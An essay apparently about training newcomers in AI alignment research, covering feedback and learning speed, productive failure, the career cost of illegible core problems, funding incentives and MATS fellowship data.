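A junior researcher whose intuitions failed to develop probably wouldn't notice, because confidence is a bad guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. Nanda has seen something similar in research, where novices usually become confident long before they have correct intuitions. Many of his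 mentees start out far too attached to a flawed idea, and watching a few exciting ideas fail helps them.

Rare feedback can also affect whether researchers learn when to give up on a problem. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, an interviewer asked Jeremy Gillen, a member of the MIRI team, how he would know when to stop. He said he mostly goes by how excited he still is about the problem's value after imagining an outsider's view or arguing with people who disagree. The arguing is a sensible check, but Kahneman and Klein tell people not to rely on a signal like excitement unless they have learned it somewhere with good feedback.

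A mentor's verdict can partly substitute for a test. When Peter Barnett predicted where Nate Soares would expect a proposal to fail, he could check by asking Soares. That is a fair way to learn Soares's judgment, but whether it also taught Barnett about alignment depends on whether Soares is right. Barnett seems to have noticed this problem himself, since at the end of the project he was stepping back to work out what he actually believed.

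### How much failure is too much

Thomas Kwa, Gillen's less contented teammate, had a rule of thumb that someone who wants to gain a skill should probably choose tasks at which they succeed at least half the time. He told his interviewers that, by this standard, the team had picked problems that were too hard for learning deconfusion.

Gillen found the complaint odd, because much of what they were there to learn was how to make vague problems concrete, and he thought they had done that quite a few times. He and Kwa may have counted different things as successes. Gillen had several small models that could be worked through on paper, but even he says that most directions didn't produce a well-posed problem that led to further progress.

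Kwa offers no evidence for his fifty per cent. The closest formal result comes from Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*. They imagine a learner who has to sort things into two categories, for example by saying whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let Δ stand for the strength of the true signal, which is large when the case is easy. The learner doesn't perceive Δ itself but a noisy version of it,

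h = Δ + n,

where n is random noise with standard deviation σ. The learner answers correctly when h is above zero. If β = 1/σ is the learner's precision, the chance of a mistake is F(−βΔ), where F(x) is the probability that noise with a standard deviation of one falls below x.

The learner improves by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, in which it keeps adjusting itself in the direction that cuts its errors fastest. How much it gains from a case depends on how far a small increase in its precision, β, would lower the error rate. That amount is Δ × p(βΔ), where Δ is the strength of the signal and p is the height of the bell curve. On a very easy case the learner is nearly always right, so more precision hardly helps. On a very hard case Δ is close to zero, so the learner is almost guessing however precise it is. The gain is largest at βΔ = 1, where the signal is as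 strong as the typical noise. The error rate there is F(−1), or 15.87%, so the learner learns fastest when it gets about 85% of cases right. As it improves, the cases have to become harder to keep it at that level.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by simulating two artificial neural networks and a model of how monkeys learn the dots task. All three learned fastest at about 85% accuracy. The best accuracy depends on the shape of the noise, though, and is 82% and 75% for two other shapes.

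The 85% figure doesn't show that Kwa's 50% was too lenient, because the two apply to different kinds of problem. With two categories, random guessing gets half the answers right, and a learner held at that level in this model learns nothing. Kwa was talking about open-ended problems, where a random guess almost never works and succeeding half the time takes skill. The 85% result also covers only certain kinds of learner. One that remembered everything and updated its beliefs perfectly would learn the same from a given set of examples whether the hard ones came first or last. Robert Wilson wouldn't tell students to aim for a B average, according to Medical Xpress (2019), though he suspects that those who ace every class learn less than those who struggle and keep up.

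The reasoning about very hard cases seems to apply, at least loosely, to the graduate. If all her ideas about the vault will fail whether she thinks well or badly, she can't learn from the failures which way of thinking was better.

A mentor could look for practice at a better level of difficulty. One candidate is Raemon's puzzle exercise in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, since players soon find out how good their judgment was. Nobody yet knows how much skill at puzzles would carry over to research. Raemon told Kwa he would also like to see a curriculum for the deconfusion step itself. *Rationality Research Report* explains that alignment training programmes haven't invested much in deliberate practice because it is demanding and unpleasant.

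### Struggling before the lesson

The best counterevidence comes from classrooms. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) uses the example of teaching standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Teachers usually explain the concept and the procedure, then set problems. In productive failure, students first try to solve a problem that needs the concept, and usually come up with several inadequate solutions. The teacher then builds on their attempts to explain the proper one.

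Having students try problems before instruction works rather well. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur pooled 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, between students who tried problems first and students who had instruction first. On tests of understanding and of applying ideas in new settings, the problem-first students did better by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). This puts the average problem-first student ahead of about 64% of those who had instruction first. The two groups carried out procedures about equally well. The advantage tended to be larger in studies that followed Kapur's design more closely.

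Some caution is in order because Kapur developed the method and the review included only articles that cited the main papers about it. Sinha and Kapur also calculated a second figure of 0.87, meant to account for unpublished results. Such corrections usually shrink an effect, so 0.36 is the safer figure. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a report from ETH Zurich, describes a university course where about 60% of students did optional exercises of this type before the lectures. Their success rate was 20 percent higher than the usual 55%, but students who volunteer for extra work might well have done better anyway.

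Even if the finding holds in full, it is hard to apply to an open problem. The students in these studies struggled for hours or days, and then someone who knew the answer explained it. Instruction that built on the students' own solutions was one of the best predictors of a large effect. The graduate can't get that instruction after her twelve weeks of struggle, because nobody knows the answer yet.

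Sinha and Kapur also found exceptions that seem to resemble the graduate's situation. Learners did slightly better with instruction first when the goal was a general skill, such as how to design a fair experiment. Sinha and Kapur suggest that learners who explore without guidance may not get a clear sign of which actions failed. Children in the second to fifth grades also did slightly better with instruction first, perhaps because they didn't know enough to make their early attempts useful. Research taste is closer to a general skill than to a concept such as standard deviation, and the graduate is a beginner at it. However, these were small effects in schoolwork, and very few of the studies involved professionals.

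Productive failure fits best where somebody already understands part of the core problem. The graduate could spend two days inventing ways to train an honest question-answerer, then read the counterexamples that Christiano and colleagues published in 2021. Gillen did something like this by accident when his toy agent led him back to questions that MIRI had already studied. Results like these support letting a newcomer struggle for a few days if a lesson follows, but they provide little evidence about months of struggle without one.

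### What the mentees say they learned

The members of the MIRI team do name things they learned, two of them repeatedly. One is seeing why a proposal will fail. Kwa recalls that many of the proposals they considered seemed to fail because of two difficulties. A capable AI may reason about its own thinking and change how it works, and the concepts people used to state its goal may stop meaning what those people intended. The other is recognizing their own past confusion. Barnett says he can now see where his views from a year earlier were confused.

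The other skill is making a vague question concrete, as Gillen did by building and repairing his toy agent. This gave him quick feedback on paper that the problem itself did not offer. Kwa never found a reliable way to start, so he rarely got such feedback. That may partly explain why they differed in how much they felt they had gained.

All of this is self-reported, so it's hard to say how much they gained. Bird Concept and colleagues include a remark from Kwa in the comments that followed. He said many of the team felt they had learned a lot, but he couldn't say how much of his own improvement came from Soares's way of thinking.

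Both men looked for faster feedback afterward. Kwa wanted projects with better feedback loops, and hoped to work his way up from clean computer-science problems to mildly confused concepts. Gillen still thought the confusing problems were the most valuable, but he planned to practise on similar problems with firmer foundations, such as proving that an optimisation algorithm does what it should, or giving a toy agent a goal that is hard to observe. He wanted to find out how good he was at such problems, to better judge whether to give up on the harder ones.

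## Why core work leaves little to show, and what that does to a career

The graduate may learn a good deal from twelve weeks on the vault problem, but her next employer won't have seen her learn it. The employer will look for work that is easy to assess, and she has only notes on eight ideas that didn't work.

Most results on a core problem look like hers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's November 2025 advice to people who want to work on the core is to play the builder-breaker game with proposals for safe AI, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and to keep at each proposal until they find the fundamental reason it can't work. That may be good training, but it mainly produces proposals that nobody will use. A counterexample often takes one paragraph to state and looks obvious afterwards, so an outsider can't tell whether it took her an afternoon or a month. The counterexample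 may not be new either, since the Alignment Research Center had already broken every method it had thought of.

Core questions also have no agreed form. Benson-Tilsen says there is no list of the core problems and that newcomers can't get the questions by reading. On the grid world, the graduate could report what share of thefts her detector caught, and anyone could compare it with another detector's score. If she instead spends a month making a vague worry slightly clearer, only someone who already had the worry will notice the improvement. AI Safety at UCLA, which ran a weekend workshop for people who wanted to test their aptitude for theory, found that progress in theoretical alignment "can feel nebulous" and thinks this puts people off trying it.

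Few people can judge the work, and fewer have a reason to. *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out plans for a peer-reviewed journal, describes feedback on research forums as fast but very uneven, often with no deep expert review except for the most popular posts. A beginner's account of a failed idea is unlikely to be that popular. Formal review is also biased against unfamiliar work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

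Core work leaves little to show partly because of researchers' publishing habits. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and they didn't know how to write such papers. A mentor can get by like this for years, but his mentee needs to reach people who have never heard of her, and he may be unable to teach her how.

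### The price Benson-Tilsen describes

Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems tend to be illegible, and that people who work on them will on average get less funding, fewer research positions, less mentorship and fewer collaborators. The problems are also much harder. These disadvantages can reinforce each other, because a mentee with little guidance is less likely to produce a result that would attract more guidance.

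He recommends doing some legible work alongside the core problem and keeping open the option to leave, and he says people often make unnecessary sacrifices. He would rather someone openly decided that the sacrifice was too great than took a loosely related job and pretended it addressed the hard part. He also says his guide isn't for people who mainly want a job. A mentor who steers a newcomer to the core should probably pass that warning on, since many newcomers want to help with the problem and also need a job soon.

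All this is Benson-Tilsen's own judgment. He wrote the guide in a day, without evidence or caveats, after about ten years of trying to solve the hard problems and mentoring others with what he calls unknown success.

Wei Dai reached a similar view from a different starting point in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, also from November 2025. Dai worries most about problems that company leaders and policymakers can't easily understand, because they may deploy a dangerous system while such a problem is unsolved. Researchers and funders are likely to find the same problems hard to understand and so neglect them. Dai concludes that making one of these problems legible is almost as good as solving it.

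Commenters objected that companies already release models despite well-known unsolved problems, so making a problem legible may not stop a release. Several also asked for a concrete example of an illegible problem, and Dai later wrote a second post partly to provide some. If Dai is right, the neglect of these problems is a good reason to work on them, but it also makes it hard to get paid for doing so.

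### What an employer can learn from silence

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this affects hiring. Suppose an able researcher has an 80% chance of getting a visible result on a tractable problem and a 5% chance on a core problem. For a weak researcher, the chances are 30% and 1%. An employer who knows nothing else about a graduate starts by assuming she is equally likely to be able or weak.

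Let a be the able researcher's chance of a result and w the weak researcher's. If the graduate has no result, the probability that she is able is

(1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − w)].

For the tractable problem this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. For the core problem it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or 49%.

| | Tractable problem | Core problem |
|---|---|---|
| Able researcher gets a result | 80% | 5% |
| Weak researcher gets a result | 30% | 1% |
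| Chance that she is able, if she has a result | 73% | 83% |
| Chance that she is able, if she has none | 22% | 49% |

An employer who reasons this way learns almost nothing about the graduate from her lack of results on a core problem, because nearly everyone fails at such problems. About thirty failed core attempts would count against her as much as one failed tractable project. A mentor who favors core work could fairly tell her that no sensible employer will think worse of her for failing at it.

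But employers need positive evidence before they hire someone. Suppose this one must be at least 60% confident that an applicant is able. Only applicants with a result meet that threshold, whichever problem they chose, so the able researcher gets the job 80% of the time after tractable work and 5% of the time after core work. When she is rejected after core work, the employer has still treated her fairly, because her twelve weeks produced no evidence in her favour.

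She would be much safer if she had started with a reputation. If the employer had already been 80% sure of her, perhaps because of a strong doctorate, her lack of results on the core problem would lower that only to 79%, and she would still get the job. A failed year on a core problem harms an established researcher far less than it harms a beginner.

An employer with a lower bar of 40% would help the graduate but wouldn't be choosing well, because it would accept every applicant who had worked on a core problem, including all the weak ones. Few employers can do that when they have many applicants per job. Competition is fierce even at the training stage, where applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years.

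### Employers who ignore difficulty

The employer in this example knows how hard the vault problem is and allows for it. An employer who ignored that difficulty would treat the graduate's lack of results like a failure on the grid world and put her at 22% instead of 49%, which is below even the 40% bar.

Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013) found in *Inflated Applicants* that experienced professionals make roughly this mistake. They asked 23 admissions staff at a selective American university to assess nine fictional applicants from colleges that graded generously, moderately or harshly. The staff knew each college's average grade and were told that the colleges were similar in quality and selectivity. The staff admitted 72% of the applicants from the generous colleges and 12% of those from the harsh ones. An applicant well above average at a harsh college got in 26% of the time, slightly less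 often than one equally far below average at a generous college.

Swift and colleagues then asked 129 executives to rate airport managers for promotion. Managers at airports where flights usually left on time scored about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than managers at less punctual airports who had done equally well relative to their airport's record. Real admissions decisions at four business schools mostly showed a similar tendency to favor applicants from colleges that graded generously, though those colleges may also have been better in ways the analysis missed.

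An employer in alignment may well know the vault problem's reputation, which would help the graduate. But the admissions staff could see the average grade and still didn't allow for it properly, and nobody can give an employer a comparable figure for the vault problem.

Research communities may have a reason to reward only visible results, even if they wish people took more risks. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models a scientist who privately chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. The community sees only the results and decides how much money and prestige to give for a result of each value. Gross and Bergstrom define a project's risk as the chance that full effort still produces nothing publishable. If the able researcher's invented success rates assume full effort, the risk is 20% on the grid world and 95% on the vault problem.

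Nobody can tell whether a scientist's project failed because it was risky or because the scientist didn't work hard. Rewarding failures well therefore gives scientists little reason to work hard, while rewarding them badly leads scientists to work hard on safe projects. Very large prizes for major discoveries would bring back the risky projects, but would also leave many scientists with nothing to live on. Gross and Bergstrom show that scientists who set their own reward system would accept too much caution to avoid this. As a result, their CVs don't list "risky undertakings gone bust".

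The model treats all scientists as equally able and gives each a single project, so it covers hidden effort but not hidden ability. An employer looking at the graduate's record has to wonder about both her effort and her ability. Her mentor can at least confirm that she worked hard and describe how well she reasoned when an idea failed.

A mentor's reference may be worth more in AI safety than in most fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told the publication Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This protects a mentee whose mentor is well connected, but it also means her prospects can depend on the opinion of one person, who may be among the few able to judge her work.

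### What happens after an early setback

No study seems to follow alignment trainees long enough to show whether a fruitless first project harms their careers. The nearest good evidence comes from medical research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examines junior scientists who applied for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. The study compares 623 applicants who just missed the funding line with 561 who just cleared it. The two groups were similar on all eleven characteristics measured, including earlier publications and citations, so which side of the line someone fell on was probably close to luck.

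Just missing the grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by an estimated 12.6 percentage points over ten years. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the papers they published in the five years after the funding decision were in the top 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

This alone doesn't prove that early failure is good for people, because the rejection may have driven out the weaker scientists, which would raise the average of those who remained without improving anybody. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the scientists who persevered.

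A larger replication makes that conclusion doubtful. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, analysed more than 100,000 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near-miss applicants who reapplied had higher citation rates between applications than narrow winners who reapplied. But the advantage disappeared when Traag and colleagues counted all near-miss applicants, whether or not they reapplied. They suspect that rejected scientists tend to reapply only if their work has gone well in the meantime, while winners reapply either way. Removing the weakest winners from the comparison can't fully correct for this. One reviewer of the paper thought the supplementary results showed the effect at only one of the six funders.

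Early success seems to bring more money later. Traag and colleagues found that 20% of narrow winners got later-career funding, compared with 18% of near misses. The gap is small and rather uncertain near the funding line, and arises mainly because winners apply again more often, not because reviewers favour them. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 British applicants who reached the final stage of a competition. The winners later brought in more research income, but overall they didn't publish more or get more citations than similar applicants who lost, though women who won were cited more than women who didn't.

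The scientists who left after a near miss had looked as promising on paper as the narrow winners. The later papers of those who stayed are no comfort to those who left, and can't show what they would have done with the grant. Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't justify putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists.

All of these applicants had enough of a record to apply for a grant in their own name, and their setback was a rejection rather than months without a result. The graduate would start with much less of a record. The near-miss applicants also had records as good as the winners', while hers would be thinner than that of a peer who had spent the same twelve weeks on the grid world.

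### On her own after the fellowship

If nobody hires the graduate, she can apply for a grant to continue working on her problem alone, but she would lose regular contact with the mentor who could vouch for her. After two years of independent work without a result, she would have a gap on her CV to explain, whereas a doctoral student whose thesis goes badly usually still has a supervisor and may still get a degree.

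*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes one person's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, with funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. It calls funding the main requirement because everything else depends on it. The writer says other people treated him well. This is one case, from when the field was much smaller, but it shows how short the funded part of such an attempt can be.

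Established theorists also raise money in short stretches. Abram Demski, who has worked on agent foundations for many years, reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) that grants and donations covered his research for 2025 and 2026. He was already inviting donations for 2027, though he had enough money to last longer than that. Demski can point donors to years of papers and posts, but the graduate would have to ask for her second year's money before her first year was over, and describe what the first grant had paid for.

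### Making core work legible

Advocates of core work can reasonably reply to much of this that a negative result can be worth reading, like the impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues. The graduate could aim for something more modest by following Benson-Tilsen's advice to generalise boldly from a failed idea and then attack the generalisation. After her penalty for contradictory answers fails, she might conjecture that no penalty based only on the system's answers can work, and look for an exception. Whether or not she found one, she could write up one precise claim instead of eight abandoned ideas.

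Some venues are open to such work. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describes a conference journal for alignment research that judges a paper by whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than existing work. A careful account of why an attractive idea fails could pass that test. *An Alignment Journal* also plans to focus on conceptual and theoretical work at first. It notes that workshops, where such papers might otherwise go, don't provide the formal publications that help a career.

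A newcomer can get a theory paper out of core work. Demski took on four mentees in spring 2025, and two of them became coauthors of *Understanding Trust*, a paper he had drafted the year before. The draft gave them a question and a method to start with, which was a large advantage over the graduate. A mentor who can offer a junior researcher part of a half-finished paper removes much of the risk.

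A good write-up could change the hiring example considerably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an able researcher who gets no result on a core problem still writes a useful account of the failure half the time, and a weak one 15% of the time. An employer who reads a useful account should then be about 76% confident that its writer is able. The able researcher would clear the 60% bar a little over half the time instead of 5% of the time, which is still less than the 80% she could expect from tractable work. If she got no result and wrote no useful account, the employer's confidence in her would fall from 49% to 36%.

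This works only if the employer, or someone the employer trusts, can tell whether an account is useful. The organisers of the ILIAD journal were pleased with the quality of their submissions, but in *Proceedings of ILIAD* they call running it an "onerous burden" and say they found it hard to keep a consistent standard. Many employers also need people for experimental work. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how to make theoretical work more useful to empirical researchers. A mentee who can explain what her counterexample means for an experiment has a better chance with these employers.

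Writing clearly about an unclear problem takes years to learn, and even skilled attempts don't always work. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists many AI risks he has tried over the years to make clearer to other people. Looking at the whole list, he finds it hard not to feel "some hopelessness" about making all of them legible to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort.

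## What fellowships and funders reward

If the graduate wants to keep working on the vault problem after her fellowship, she will need a funder. The funder will probably know less about her work than her mentor does, and will judge her mainly by what she has produced. John Wentworth thinks that many funding decisions like this, each reasonable, can leave a field with hardly anyone working on its hardest problems.

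### Alice and Bob

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a middling university. Each joins a fellowship or gets a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem the graduate is working on. Bob spends his on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

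By the end, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She also realises that she has no way to make progress on it, so she switches to technical governance, the technical side of AI policy. Bob has a few small results to show people. He feels he is getting somewhere, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. If Alice had stayed, she might have worked without success until she burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had produced nothing and stopped paying her.

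In Wentworth's account, funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something but can hardly tell whether it will affect humanity's survival, so they reward the progress. He doesn't accuse Alice or her funders of a mistake, but when this happens across a whole field, most of the people who remain are working on easy things.

The invented success rates from the hiring example give a rough idea of how fast this could happen. Averaged over able and weak researchers, the chance of a visible result was 55% on a tractable problem and 3% on a core problem. Suppose 100 newcomers start on each kind of problem, and funders, who have no preference for easy work, renew only those who get a visible result. After one round, 55 people are still working on tractable problems and 3 on core problems, so the share working on core problems has fallen from half to about 5%.

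Steering does little to change this. If mentors sent 180 of the 200 newcomers to core problems, about 5 of them would still have funding after one round, along with 11 people on tractable problems. Moving the 80 extra people to core problems would add two or three funded researchers there and leave 44 fewer on tractable problems. If Wentworth's model is right, mentors who want more people working on core problems should try to change how funders decide before sending more beginners there.

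*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes a more careful version of the idea, a simulation of laboratories that do either risky or conservative work. It ran 1,000 times for each choice of settings, with 1,000 rounds of science and evolution per run. Given enough time, all the labs end up doing the same kind of work, and that work is more often risky when risky successes earn more credit. A research community could therefore protect risky work by rewarding its successes more generously, but it would have to recognise which successes had been risky. On core alignment problems, successes are also so rare that a bigger reward would reach very few people.

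Wentworth applies similar reasoning to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive meets two clever safety researchers. One thinks alignment is so hard that nobody should be racing. The other's views seem to permit racing if the executive interprets them loosely, so he makes them company policy and keeps racing.

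Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, rather than send more people like Alice to work on the core problems. These recruits would have results to show, so they would keep their funding. He would also like them to form a community mostly separate from the present field, where colleagues would credit them for progress on the core problems.

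### Whether Bob is doing the right thing

Wentworth points out that the model works equally well if Bob's research is exactly what the world needs. Funders would still keep Bob and lose Alice, and the field would still fill up with people like Bob. So the large share of easy work in alignment doesn't show that the field has gone wrong. To argue that it has, Wentworth links to separate arguments that most current research misses the real difficulties, including Nate Soares's review of research plans.

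His harshest reviewer on LessWrong, who gave the post a score of −4, doesn't accept them and thinks that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". A month of research is worth roughly the importance of the problem multiplied by how far a month's work advances it. If Alice would make no progress on her problem next month, she should spend the month on something else, however important the problem is. On this view her story ends well, since it took her only a few months to find out that she should be doing governance.

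This reply is strong for Alice but weaker for the field. If somebody must solve a core problem before very capable AI is safe, a field in which everyone sensibly avoids that problem will fail. But a problem's tractability depends on who is working on it. Alice can be right to leave even if the field badly needs someone more experienced to take her place, and a mentor who kept her there would not be supplying that person.

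The same reviewer cites the researcher Leo Gao, who argues that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Gao thinks it would be asking a lot for alignment to be different. If he is right, Wentworth should worry less about the proportion of researchers on easy problems and more about whether enough capable people remain on the hard ones. The reviewer does agree with Wentworth that people at AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

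A more favourable reviewer gave the post +4 but would have given it as much as +9 if Wentworth hadn't assumed that researchers must confront the problem directly. This reviewer thinks people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if both are well developed. That may be good advice for experienced researchers, but most newcomers haven't yet developed that taste.

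### What MATS asks for

Wentworth names MATS as one of the places where Alice and Bob might start. Its theory track seems like a good fit for Alice. For autumn 2026, MATS describes the track's goal as lasting conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models. MATS assumes that experiments alone won't settle some of the hardest questions and acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experimental work, but it still expects fellows to produce something concrete by the end of the ten weeks.

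This requirement is less strict than it sounds. Fellows can meet it with a conceptual write-up, a technical report, a formal result or a paper, and MATS expects many of them to keep refining their results afterward. The graduate could submit a careful account of why her ideas failed. Some groups also reduce the chance that a fellow will finish with nothing. Abram Demski tries to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week, and most fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on more than one project.

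The graduate might have more trouble getting in. MATS looks for theory fellows who have shown they can do hard formal work, ideally in writing the selectors can read. One group leader requires no qualifications and looks only for very clear and curious thinking, but for most of the other groups she would probably need work she could show before she started.

The period after the ten weeks matters more for Wentworth's model, because that is when somebody decides whether to keep paying. In 2024 the main programme led to a four-month extension. Fifty fellows applied and 36 got in. MATS reports that almost all of them wanted to continue because they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only place they produced legible work. If fellows in general needed more than ten weeks to have something to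 show, a fellow working on a core problem would be in an even worse position.

Around 75% of the extension fellows eventually published something, such as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. MATS concluded that it should keep encouraging fellows to aim for publication, and that many would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines. This is sensible advice for Bob, who can estimate when his next experiment will finish, but Alice doesn't know whether she will have even a well-posed question by the deadline.

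### What the outcome figures can show

MATS's publicity gives a good idea of which achievements count. In January, MATS (2026) advertised more than 160 papers by its fellows, with over 7,800 citations. By June, it was reporting more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations, or about 60 citations per paper. These figures are impressive for a programme that began in late 2021. But a fellow who spent her time finding out why a promising idea fails would add nothing to either total unless she published her findings. The totals also don't show how many fellows tried a core problem.

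In a 2024 alumni survey, MATS got replies from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since their fellowship, most often as a post on LessWrong. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the others had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

Seventy-eight percent of respondents said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. When asked how MATS had helped them get through job applications, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned legible career capital, meaning achievements an employer can recognise. One respondent wrote that the skills and workshop paper from the programme had led directly to a job in alignment.

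None of this tests whether Alice does worse. MATS didn't break down the published results by research topic, and LessWrong posts suit conceptual work as well as experiments. A proper test would sort fellows by the kind of problem they started on, then compare how many got extensions, grants and jobs. MATS may well have the records for this.

Wentworth blames the field's troubles largely on recruiting fairly ordinary science undergraduates through student clubs, and his harshest reviewer says he is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Among the survey's respondents, 40% had at most a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. That is more training than Wentworth's description suggests, but the figures don't include what people studied, and he doesn't think a doctorate in most technical fields is enough.

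An analysis of MATS selection data, dated 10 May 2026, offers some further evidence, though its figures deserve some caution because it was published online without an author's name. By its count, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 got offers. Applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but in three cohorts they had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows. The test may be better than this suggests, because only people who got in were rated, and most of them probably scored well. Still, selectors may have rewarded test scores because they were easy to measure.

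A publication record did better. The anonymous analyst calls it the most consistent signal across cohorts and recommends that reviewers keep looking at it. But everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. So selectors can reasonably favour applicants who have published, though a publication record is only weak evidence. Bob's small results will help him get into his next programme, but Alice's better understanding of her problem will help her only if she writes it up.

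The anonymous analyst also warns against treating MATS's alumni surveys as unbiased, and describes the 123 respondents to a later one, from 2025, as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. Fellows who worked on a core problem, got nowhere and left the field are among the least likely to reply.

### Why a sensible funder pays for results

Funders, like employers, can't tell bad luck from low effort. Gross and Bergstrom use a numerical example to show how cautious this can make researchers.

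In their example, a scientist chooses how much effort to make, e, and how risky a project to take on, r. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), so it rises with effort and falls with risk. But riskier projects are more valuable when they succeed, and the average value of a published result is r. The scientist's average output is therefore

e × r(1 − r).

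This is highest with full effort and a risk of one half. Half of all projects then fail, and the average output is 0.25.

The scientist also has to make a living. A wage of w gives her utility of √w, so extra money matters less to her the more she already has, and she would rather have a steady income than gamble on a large one. Effort of e lowers her utility by 0.1e².

Suppose a funder offers a junior researcher a wage of 0.25 whatever happens. Her payoff is √0.25 − 0.1, or 0.4, if she works as hard as she can and 0.5 if she does nothing, so she does nothing. If everyone reasons this way, there will be no discoveries and the funding will soon end.

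Now suppose the funder pays her exactly what each result is worth. She works hard, because a failed project pays nothing, but she no longer chooses the risk that is best for science. Her chance of success is 1 − r, and her satisfaction grows with the average value of a success in proportion to √r, so she picks the r that maximizes (1 − r)√r, which is one third. Her chance of getting paid rises from a half to two thirds, and her average output falls to 0.22.

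| How the funder pays | What the scientist does | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| The same wage whatever happens | No work | 0 |
| The full value of each result | Full effort, risk of one third | 0.22 |
| The scheme scientists would choose for themselves | Less effort and less risk than would be best for science | 0.20 |
| Much larger rewards for major discoveries | Full effort, risk of one half | 0.25 |
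| A fixed wage for anyone seen to work hard on a project of the right risk | Full effort, risk of one half | 0.25 |

The scheme that scientists would choose for themselves produces about a fifth less output than is possible. Gross and Bergstrom prove that, under mild conditions, this kind of caution must occur when effort affects only the chance of a publishable result. When effort also improves the results, they have another example that works the same way but no general proof.

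Gross and Bergstrom use this to explain why funders often seem to contradict themselves. Many have special programmes for risky research, yet ask applicants what they produced with their last grant, which discourages them from taking risks. Gross and Bergstrom suspect that this is a reasonable compromise for people who can check only results. They also consider registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows how it will turn out. Registered reports may help people who run clinical trials or repeat earlier experiments more than they help theorists, so this option probably wouldn't do much for the graduate.

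The pressure to produce measurable work may also be increasing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* warns that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever reviewers reward. With good coding tools, Bob might finish several small projects in the time it takes Alice to discover that one idea won't work, which would make her record look even thinner next to his.

### When the funder can see the work

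Gross and Bergstrom's model has a more encouraging implication for fellowships. They find that a funder who can see how hard people work, but not how risky their projects are, can pay a fixed wage to everyone who works hard, and nobody then has a reason to avoid risky projects. Funders need to reward results mainly because they can't see effort.

Much of a graduate's effort is visible during a fellowship. She meets her mentor every week, and MATS also gives each fellow a research manager, who checks in regularly and helps with stalled projects. After twelve weeks, these people know whether she worked hard even if she has no paper, but a grantmaker who has only her application needs a paper as proof.

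MATS seems to have moved in a helpful direction here, whether or not it meant to. In 2024, fellows who wanted an extension had to find outside funding, which MATS says generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. By January 2026, MATS was offering a fully funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 75% of fellows continued into it. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work from the main programme.

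In earlier programmes that work consisted of a research plan and a poster, neither of which needs a positive result. The graduate could present a good plan and a poster about what her failed ideas have in common. But the reviewers would be comparing her poster with posters about detectors that work, and they wouldn't have seen her reasoning firsthand. Her chances would probably depend on how much weight the reviewers gave her mentor's endorsement.

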